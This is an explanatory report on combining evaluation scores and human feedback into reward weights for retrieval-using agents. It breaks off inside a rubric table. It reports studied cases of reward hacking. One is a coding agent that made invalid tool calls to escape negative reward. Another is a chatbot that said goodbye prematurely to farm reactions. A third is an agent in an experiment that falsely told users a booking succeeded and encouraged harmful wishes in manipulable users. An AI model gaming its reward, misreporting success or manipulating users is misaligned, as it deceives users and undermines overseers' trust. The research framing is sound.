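# Setting reward weights from evaluation scores and human feedback in agents that use retrieval

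## What an agent tuned by feedback is, and how the training loop runs

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act: its instructions, its tools (such as a search function), its memory, and the rules about what it may do and when. When an agent is tuned by feedback, people and automated evaluators score its outputs, a program combines the scores into a single number called the reward, and a training procedure alters the agent so that later outputs earn a higher reward. An agent is called self-tuning if developers repeat this cycle on its own outputs, though people still choose the tasks, design the scores, and usually decide which version to release.

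Every section uses the same example, an online retailer's support agent that answers customers from the company's own documents. The retailer scores each answer on correctness, on whether the documents support it, on the customer's rating and on what it cost to produce. These scores can conflict. Suppose a customer wants to return headphones that she bought 20 days ago and has opened. The general returns page allows 30 days, but a separate page allows only 14 for opened audio goods. The answer "Yes, you have 30 days" is wrong, but it will probably please her more than the truth, it costs less if the agent skips the search, and the general returns page supports it.

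*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of nearly this kind. T-Tech trained the system to answer questions about the company's referral programme, then put it into live service.

### History

Learning a reward from people predates language-model agents. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained simulated robots and Atari players to maximise it, with feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which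 predicts which output people would prefer, and then trained the language model against those predictions. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Later work added rewards that need no human rater. These come from verifiers, which are programs that check an output against a known answer, a test or a rule, and from judges, which are language models prompted to score another model's output. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call all of these proxy rewards, because each stands in for a true reward that the trainer cannot access.

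### From a task to a reward

A round of training starts with a task, here the question about the headphones. Tasks usually come from stored conversations, because using live customers would mean experimenting on them thousands of times. Stoianov and colleagues used 4,270 past support conversations, with snapshots of the customers' data so the agent could look things up offline.

Training changes the policy, which is the language model that maps an input to an output or an action. Given a question, the policy may issue a search query. The search function returns passages, the software adds them to the model's input, and the policy either searches again or answers. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any searches. The trainer collects several rollouts for the same question, and they differ because the model samples its words at random.

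The next step is to score each rollout with the reward signals. Each signal is one number that measures one quality, so the retailer has four. A verifier might score correctness, and a judge might score support. The cost signal comes from counting searches and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A reward model has to predict the customer's rating, because no customer will rate dozens of answers to her own question.

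To turn the signals into one reward, the usual practice is a weighted sum, which He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, write as

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r with a number is a reward signal and each w is its reward weight, the coefficient that sets how much the signal counts. Cost enters with a minus sign. Reward weights are easy to confuse with the model's parameters, which engineers also call "weights". The retailer has four reward weights. Somebody picks them (or writes a rule that adjusts them), they live in the scoring program, and the finished agent runs without them. The parameters are the billions of numbers inside the network, and the training algorithm sets them.

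The reward weights are few, but they matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update within days.

### From a reward to an update

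A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. On an easy question it may be the worst attempt in the group and on a hard one the best. Training therefore works with the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than the others it is compared with. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the others are rollouts of the same task, and the advantage of rollout i is

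Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take correctness as the only signal, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four rollouts of the headphones question:

| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the page on opened audio goods and answered that the 14 days had passed | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Read only the general returns page and answered "30 days" | 0 | −0.58 |
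| C | Answered "30 days" without searching | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Found the right page but gave the limit as 28 days | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. The update makes the tokens in A more probable and the tokens in the other three less probable. An outcome reward scores only the final answer and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update discourages D's good search along with its bad sentence. Over many rollouts this effect should average out, since attempts that find the right page succeed more often. A process reward addresses the problem directly by scoring intermediate steps, such as a single search. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO that uses process rewards.

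If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three rather than four inside the variance, as statisticians do for samples, would give A an advantage of 1.5.

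A more serious quirk is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose rollouts nearly all get the same result, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. If exactly one of the 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when half are correct. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but then a rare success on a hard question counts for less, and that may be the rollout the policy could learn most from.

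Because of the division, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. The weight on a single reward signal therefore has no effect, and with several signals only the ratios between the weights matter.

Each update changes the parameters slightly in the direction that the advantages indicate. GRPO uses a clipping rule from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to limit how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability. PPO also needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory that network would take up.

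Left alone, this procedure would push the reward up by whatever route it found. RLHF adds a restraint. Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the question, y the answer and r the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy under training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model it started from would have given it. E stands for the average over questions and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, after the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and β sets its strength. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses 2.3β from its reward. With β at 0.1, that is 0.23. (Ouyang and colleagues' full objective has a further term, which keeps the model practised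 on ordinary text so that it does not lose ground on standard benchmarks.)

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the outputs it was trained on. As the policy moves away from those outputs, it may produce answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the reward this way, without serving the goal behind it, is called reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath* keeps the penalty but subtracts it in the training objective instead of in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04. In Ouyang and colleagues' form, the scale of the reward matters, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. In GRPO, normalisation removes that scale before the penalty is applied.

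Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that several recent projects have abandoned it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They also warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge. The retailer uses both, so it should probably keep the penalty.

### Evaluating the new version

After the update, the policy gives different answers and the old scores no longer describe it, so the next round needs fresh rollouts. The developers also need a test that was not part of training, preferably with a score they trust more than the reward.

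Stoianov and colleagues set aside 500 conversations for this purpose and then tested the agent on customers. In an eight-day randomised comparison with the company's older scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Closing a conversation doesn't always solve the customer's problem, but repeat contact within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The gain over the bot is weak evidence of the tuning's value, because in an earlier nine-day trial GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without training for the task, compared with 84.4% for the tuned agent. The benefit of tuning was that a 27-billion-parameter model the company could run itself did nearly as well as GPT-5.5.

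The same trial shows why a separate evaluation is worth doing. One variant of the agent had an extra reward for matching templates of human operators' answers. A judge calibrated against human annotations preferred this variant in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. But with real customers, the variant closed 78.6% of conversations, almost six percentage points less than the version without the reward.

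### What the update changes

So far the update has meant a change to the model's parameters, but it can instead change what surrounds the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the parameters and Σ is the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. This report uses "configuration" for Σ, meaning everything around the model that developers can change without retraining it, including retrieval settings and checks. According to the paper, parameter updates are slower and more expensive but give stable gains across tasks, while changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo.

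Which one to change depends on what went wrong. If the retailer extends the limit for opened audio goods to 21 days, somebody should edit the page rather than retrain a model to remember the new number. If the agent has the right page in its input and still misquotes it, as in rollout D, editing the page is unlikely to help.

Feedback that changes the configuration can be written text as well as a number. In the methods that *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) tabulates, numerical feedback often changes parameters and written feedback often changes only the model's context, with exceptions in both directions. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, an agent for on-call technical support that revises its knowledge base using human analysts' answers. Vigil treats a customer's click on "Accept" as strong endorsement. Customers have no button for disapproval, so a second agent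 reviews the answers that nobody accepted.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for Meituan's food delivery business whose failures are diagnosed before any training. An outside model inspects the agent around the clock, and each confirmed failure is traced either to the agent's own model or to a component, such as a tool or a written procedure. Faulty components go to their owners for repair. Only the model's own errors lead to training, which uses no reward. The model instead learns to match what it would have done had it seen the diagnosis and a corrected version. A person approved each release. Over five rounds, the share of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, but accuracy on simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, so the size of the improvement depends on the score used. User satisfaction started 4.6 points below that of the commercial model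 the agent was to replace and ended 1.7 points above it, which is some reason to believe the larger change.

### Where retrieval enters the loop

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering with documents fetched from a collection or the web. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a language model, which stores knowledge in its parameters, with a searchable index of Wikipedia. A retriever finds the passages that best match the question, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model draws on them to write its answer. The combined system produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. RAG is also practical for companies because they can update the documents every week without changing the model. A simple RAG system searches once for every question, while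 a search agent decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

In a training loop, the reward can encourage an agent to retrieve. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes policies that learn whether, when and how to search under rewards that weigh correct answers against the resources that retrieval uses. Giving retrieval more weight in the reward does not always improve the results. When Stoianov and colleagues gave the retrieval part of their reward a weight of 0.2, the share of text answers that a judge flagged as hallucinations (unsupported or distorted claims, or breaches of the response rules) fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but at a weight of 0.4 it was 30.7%.

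Retrieved documents also serve as evidence in scoring. A judge can split an answer into individual claims and check each one against the passages the agent retrieved. People do not always answer from the documents, which complicates this. In T-Tech's logs, about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies lacked full support in the sources available to the agent. An agent trained to copy those replies would learn to assert things it could not check.

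Developers can also tune the retriever and its documents. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training a search agent and training its retriever, and holds the retriever fixed while the agent learns. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) has support staff score how relevant the fetched documents were and flag missing knowledge.

These roles interact. In rollout B the agent read only the general returns page, and a judge that compares "30 days" with that page will find the answer well supported. If the retailer then improves its search so that it also returns the page on audio goods, the same answer will fail the same check, even though the policy has not changed.

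## Turning human ratings into a reward

Training requires a number for every rollout, but most rollouts never reach a customer. The retailer does have records of past reactions: choices between two drafts, thumbs up or down, grades out of five, replies that staff rewrote, and what customers did next. How a reward model learns from these reactions depends on their type.

### Choices between two answers

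People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one, so reward models usually learn from pairs. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each answer a positive strength p and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, raters choose it three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the reward model produces a score r and the strength is e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the form that Ackermann and colleagues use:

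P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "Yes, you have 30 days" and 0.2 to the correct reply about the 14-day limit. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the customer prefers the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If she does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she prefers the correct reply, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Choices with a lower predicted probability also change the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of one minus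 the predicted probability of the actual choice. This is about 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. A score of 0 therefore does not mean "neutral", and 1.2 on one question may not mean the same as 1.2 on another. This is not a problem for GRPO, because it subtracts the group mean.

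The unit of the scores is as arbitrary as their zero. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer, so the gap measures how consistently raters prefer that answer, not how much better it is. If 95% of raters prefer a reply without a typing error, the gap is 2.9. If only 60% prefer a reply with the correct return period, because the others miss the mistake in the alternative, the gap is 0.4, although that mistake harms the customer far more than a typing error. Where every rater agrees, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so the spread of the scores depends partly on when the engineers stop training.

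None of this matters much while the reward model is the only signal, but it does once the retailer adds the model's scores to another signal. For example, the other signal could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a weight of 0.5 on each signal. The wrong answer then gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the right one gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so they tie. Doubling the reward model's scores leaves its ranking of answers unchanged, but the wrong answer now wins by 1.2 to 0.7. Halving the original scores makes the right answer win by 0.55 to 0.3.

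Reward models are also less accurate than the formula might suggest. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies. All ten scored below 0.74 for area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly because a choice reduces many considerations to one bit. A customer who prefers the 30-day answer doesn't record whether she liked its tone, its brevity or its content. When Oprea and Bâra added four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the reply was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt), the best score rose to 0.84. But predicting raters better doesn't necessarily produce a better reward. If raters favour long replies, a model that measures length may just reproduce that bias more closely.

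### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves and skips the reward model. It relies on a fact about the objective with a KL penalty described earlier: for any reward r, the best possible policy π satisfies r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

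loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the score, which avoids training a second model and generating fresh rollouts, but it is less flexible. As Oprea and Bâra point out, a separate reward model can be audited on its own and reused to rank or filter answers. It also produces a number that the retailer can multiply by a reward weight. With DPO, the preference pairs already set the trade-off between pleasing the customer and being correct. To change it, the retailer has to relabel pairs or mix several losses, then train the policy again. A verifier's result also has to be converted into a pair before DPO can use it.

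### Thumbs, grades and corrections

Most products collect reactions to single answers rather than comparisons between two. Developers usually turn these reactions into a reward by training a classifier to predict the probability of a positive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a classifier for Meta's AI chatbot, using the heart, or "Love", reaction. They chose this signal because it correlated with whether users came back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

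Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% were positive. They counted every message without a heart as a negative, but the absence of a heart is weak evidence of dislike, so the negatives are noisy. Because the training set has a higher share of positives than live messages do, the classifier overstates the probability of a heart. A prediction of 50% corresponds to less than 1% among live messages. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts recorded in live tests.

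Grades carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Comparing grades that the same person gave to two answers removes some of this difference, since a generous rater is generous to both. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to grade pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as speed, focus and side harms, and then to pick the better plan. A logistic regression of the choice on the grades gives each criterion a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.4 means that one more point on that criterion multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.5. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the score is a weighted sum of the grades, and the coefficients are natural candidates for reward weights.

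These weights may not suit every task. Raters generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, but they gave more weight to respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental-health support and less weight to communication in scenarios about social media.

If a member of the retailer's staff rewrites the agent's reply, the two versions form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen answer. The agent can also be trained to imitate the rewrite, much as Meituan's CARE system learned from corrected versions of its failures without any reward. The amount of text changed is an unreliable measure of the original reply's quality. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" alters one number but reverses the answer, while a colleague with strong views on greetings may rewrite half of a correct reply.

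### Learning from what users do

Users also give feedback without meaning to, by accepting a suggestion, editing it or asking again. The company behind the coding editor Cursor has trained two products on such behaviour and has described how.

The first is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

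0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero, because staying silent is one of the options. Cursor could demand a different acceptance rate by changing the two numbers.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones, which looks like an improvement.

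Someone still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of the same loop in which a suggestion counts as not accepted if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule counts a good suggestion as not accepted if the programmer spends eleven seconds reading it before pressing Tab.

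*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, updates the model, runs tests to catch regressions, and can release a new version about every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them about its own product.

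The same account reports two faults in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward, Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting these calls as failures fixed the problem. Later, because part of the reward came from the edits themselves, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

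Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to sustain, because real users trying to get work done will not put up with them. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. Programmers can often see within the hour that code doesn't work, but the retailer's customer won't find out that she had 14 days to return her headphones, not 30, until the warehouse refuses them, and by then she may have already rated the answer.

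### Turning comments into criteria

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a written comment can explain what the rater liked or disliked, but it isn't a number, so it can't be used directly as a reward. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for converting open-ended comments into criteria that a judge can apply to new rollouts.

The method first splits each comment into aspects and links each aspect to something the agent did. If a customer writes "Friendly, but the return period was wrong", it should link a positive aspect to the agent's greeting and a negative one to its use of the general returns page. A language model then groups similar behaviours from many comments into a few metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge marks every rollout +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each metric.

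The method compares the judge's marks with the original comments to check whether the metrics capture what people care about. Coverage is the share of aspects in the comments that match one of the judge's marks. Redundancy is the share of marks that match nothing in the comments. The program generates 20 sets of between 4 and 13 metrics, keeps those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, picks the least redundant of these, and searches again around that size.

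Zhu and colleagues tested this on agents that browse the web, collaborate with people, hold social conversations and play text games. The best coverage ranged from 60% for the social conversations to 88% for the two sets of web tasks, and it fell by less than five points on comments not used to create the metrics. Without the examples, coverage on the collaborative tasks dropped by up to 30%. Human reviewers fully agreed with the program's output in 95% of sampled cases for splitting comments, 92% for judging and 90% for matching. They didn't check the grouping step directly because it would have taken too long.

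The induced metrics were often more specific than the categories experts had drawn up. For one web agent, AutoLibra divided the experts' category "navigation stuck" into metrics such as error recovery and redundant steps. It also found two frequent problems missing from the experts' list, poor search strategy and poor final summaries. It missed the agent's trouble interpreting images because it looks only at behaviour. The comments are also a weakness, because five of the paper's own authors wrote all of them except those on the collaborative tasks, which came from real users.

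The researchers also used the metrics to improve an agent that plays a puzzle game, in three stages. Before each stage, people commented on 18 rollouts, three for each of 6 of the game's 40 tasks. A language model then revised the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the new metrics. The success rate over all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, though nobody had optimised for success directly. In the third stage, performance dipped as the agent began to overthink. The researchers changed only the prompt, and left using the metrics as rewards for reinforcement learning to future work.

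### Trained reward model or written criteria

Once a developer has written criteria, they can train a reward model or have a judge apply the criteria directly. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agents had to recover from harm they had already caused, such as posting a file of employees' personal data in a public chat channel.

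Twenty raters with programming skills compared recovery plans and explained their choices, and the researchers derived the eight criteria above from their explanations. They then collected 1,130 judgements on pairs of plans from 230 raters. At test time, the agent wrote ten candidate plans for each incident. In one version, GPT-4.1, prompted with the criteria, compared the plans two at a time and picked the winner. In the other, a reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the human judgements, scored the plans and picked the one with the highest score.

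Human evaluators then compared complete recoveries on 50 tasks. On a chess-style rating scale, the judge scored 75 points above the unaided agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reward model scored 120 points above it. These differences mean that people would prefer the judge's recoveries to the unaided agent's 61% of the time, and the reward model's 67% of the time. Both gains were statistically significant. It is less certain that the reward model is better than the judge, because the reported tests compare the methods with the unaided agent, not with each other, and the 45-point gap between them corresponds to a preference of only about 56%.

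Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model did better because it learned how the importance of each criterion changes with the situation, whereas the judge had to guess. That fits their regression results. Another possibility is that the reward model learned preferences that the evaluators shared with the earlier raters but that the criteria didn't cover. That would help a retailer predict ratings, but it would not make the recoveries safer.

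### What ratings miss

The raters in that study agreed only slightly more often than chance. On 130 pairs that two people judged independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters picked each plan about half the time, they agreed on roughly 57% of pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, but careless rating or very similar plans would produce the same statistic. The reward model still helped, presumably because a weak common tendency emerges from a thousand judgements, but a single score hides the disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same score, as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

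The people who give ratings may also be few or unusual. Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors. Meta had far more users, but their hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and they often left one when saying goodbye. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

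They then used this model as a reward. They trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and set the weight for predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Since the starting rate was 0.1%, the larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart.

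Users can approve of answers that don't benefit them, sometimes with serious consequences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs up and down from simulated users. They used KTO, which, like DPO, needs no separate reward model but accepts ratings of single answers. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 opening situations in all. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket and met an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the trained agent told them that the booking had succeeded.

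In a setting that resembled therapy, only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the agent for encouraging a harmful wish. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model identified them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

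The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the behaviour. Using a judge to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the agent stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of the trip. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in products.

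*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Even the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably correct for this, and sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

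These data are observational, so they don't show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the assistant. Still, the pattern matches what OpenAI described after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Developers also can't count on users to correct their ratings later. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, but most who acted on false beliefs Claude had endorsed kept believing them.

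The retailer has an advantage over most because it eventually learns whether a return went through and whether the customer had to write again. It could use those outcomes to check which highly rated answers were wrong. Training directly on the outcomes would be more difficult. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single response than immediate reactions are.

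## Turning automated evaluation scores into a reward

An automated evaluator, unlike a customer, can score every rollout as soon as it ends. Some evaluators only compare strings, while others use a language model to grade the whole answer. Evaluators that involve more judgement can handle a wider range of answers, but they also go wrong in more ways.

### Comparing with a known answer

Exact match returns 1 if the agent's answer is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and 0 otherwise. As long as the reference is right, it almost never rewards a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. For example, if the reference is "14 days", the answer "two weeks" gets 0.

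Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The wrong answer "30 days" shares one word with the reference answer "14 days" and gets an F1 score of 2 / 4 = 0.5. The correct sentence "Opened audio goods can only be returned within 14 days" shares two words but has ten, so it scores 4 / 12 = 0.33. F1 counts every word equally, even the number that makes the answer right or wrong. Developers often avoid this problem by having the agent mark a short final answer and scoring only that, which leaves the rest of the reply unscored.

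### Tests and state checks

When an agent writes code or operates a system, a program can check the result instead of the wording. A unit test runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) groups unit tests with exact match and F1 as verifiable rewards because a program computes each score.

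A state check does the same for actions. If the support agent says it has registered a return, a program can look in the order database for a return with the right customer and item. It compares the system's state after the rollout with the intended state, and gives 1, 0 or the share of checks passed. This would catch an agent that falsely claims success, but not one that registers the return and also cancels an unrelated order, unless one of the checks covered that.

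A verifier can also give graded scores. *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that design teams of agents for scientific data analysis, scores each reported metric during training as

s = 0.10 × sanity + 0.40 × target + 0.50 × reference

Sanity is 1 if the result is a valid, finite number, and target is 1 if it meets a required threshold. Reference measures how close the result is to one that a single agent obtained earlier. A valid result that misses the target but scores 0.9 on reference earns 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Partial credit helps when no candidate meets the target, but it makes half the reward depend on another agent's result. If that result is wrong, repeating the mistake can earn a higher reward than correcting it.

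### Rules

A rule states a property that every answer should have, such as "name the policy page" or "stay under 120 words". The evaluator needs only the answer and returns 1 or 0 for each rule. According to *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), DeepSeek used rules for accuracy and format to limit reward hacking when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Rules about form don't detect false content. The false answer "You have 30 days" satisfies both of the retailer's rules if it names the general returns page as its source. Credit for form can also make the reward a misleading measure of progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for wrong answers in the right format. Early in training, all three versions gave exactly matching answers 4.5% to 4.8% of the time, but their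 average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113, respectively. In one set of runs, the version with the format credit later reached the highest reward but had the lowest peak rate of exact matches. That peak was only about one percentage point below the others, so the format credit may not have done harm, but the higher reward didn't show that the agent was better.

### Judges

It is hard to write a program that checks whether a reply answers the customer's question, so developers can use a language model as a judge. The model takes the question, the reply, some instructions and perhaps a reference answer, then returns a grade, a preference or a yes-or-no verdict. Developers can also use the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as a finer score.

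The same judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Wang and Xiong had Llama-3-8B-Instruct decide 100 times whether an answer satisfied a rule, and repeated this for many answers and rules. On average, about 84% of the verdicts agreed with the majority. Wang and Xiong removed this randomness during training by always taking the model's most probable output, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. A judge also has only its input and what it learned in training, so it can't take account of a page it wasn't given.

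### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric divides the judge's task into criteria, each with a weight. The judge marks each criterion k as met (s_k = 1) or not met (s_k = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write as

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Suppose the support agent replies, "Opened headphones have a 14-day return limit, so it's too late to send them back." Call this answer A. Answer B is "Hi, thanks for writing! You have 30 days, so you can still return them. Just print a label from your account." The retailer's rubric has four criteria:

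| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct return limit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a next step | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Greets the customer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays under 120 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

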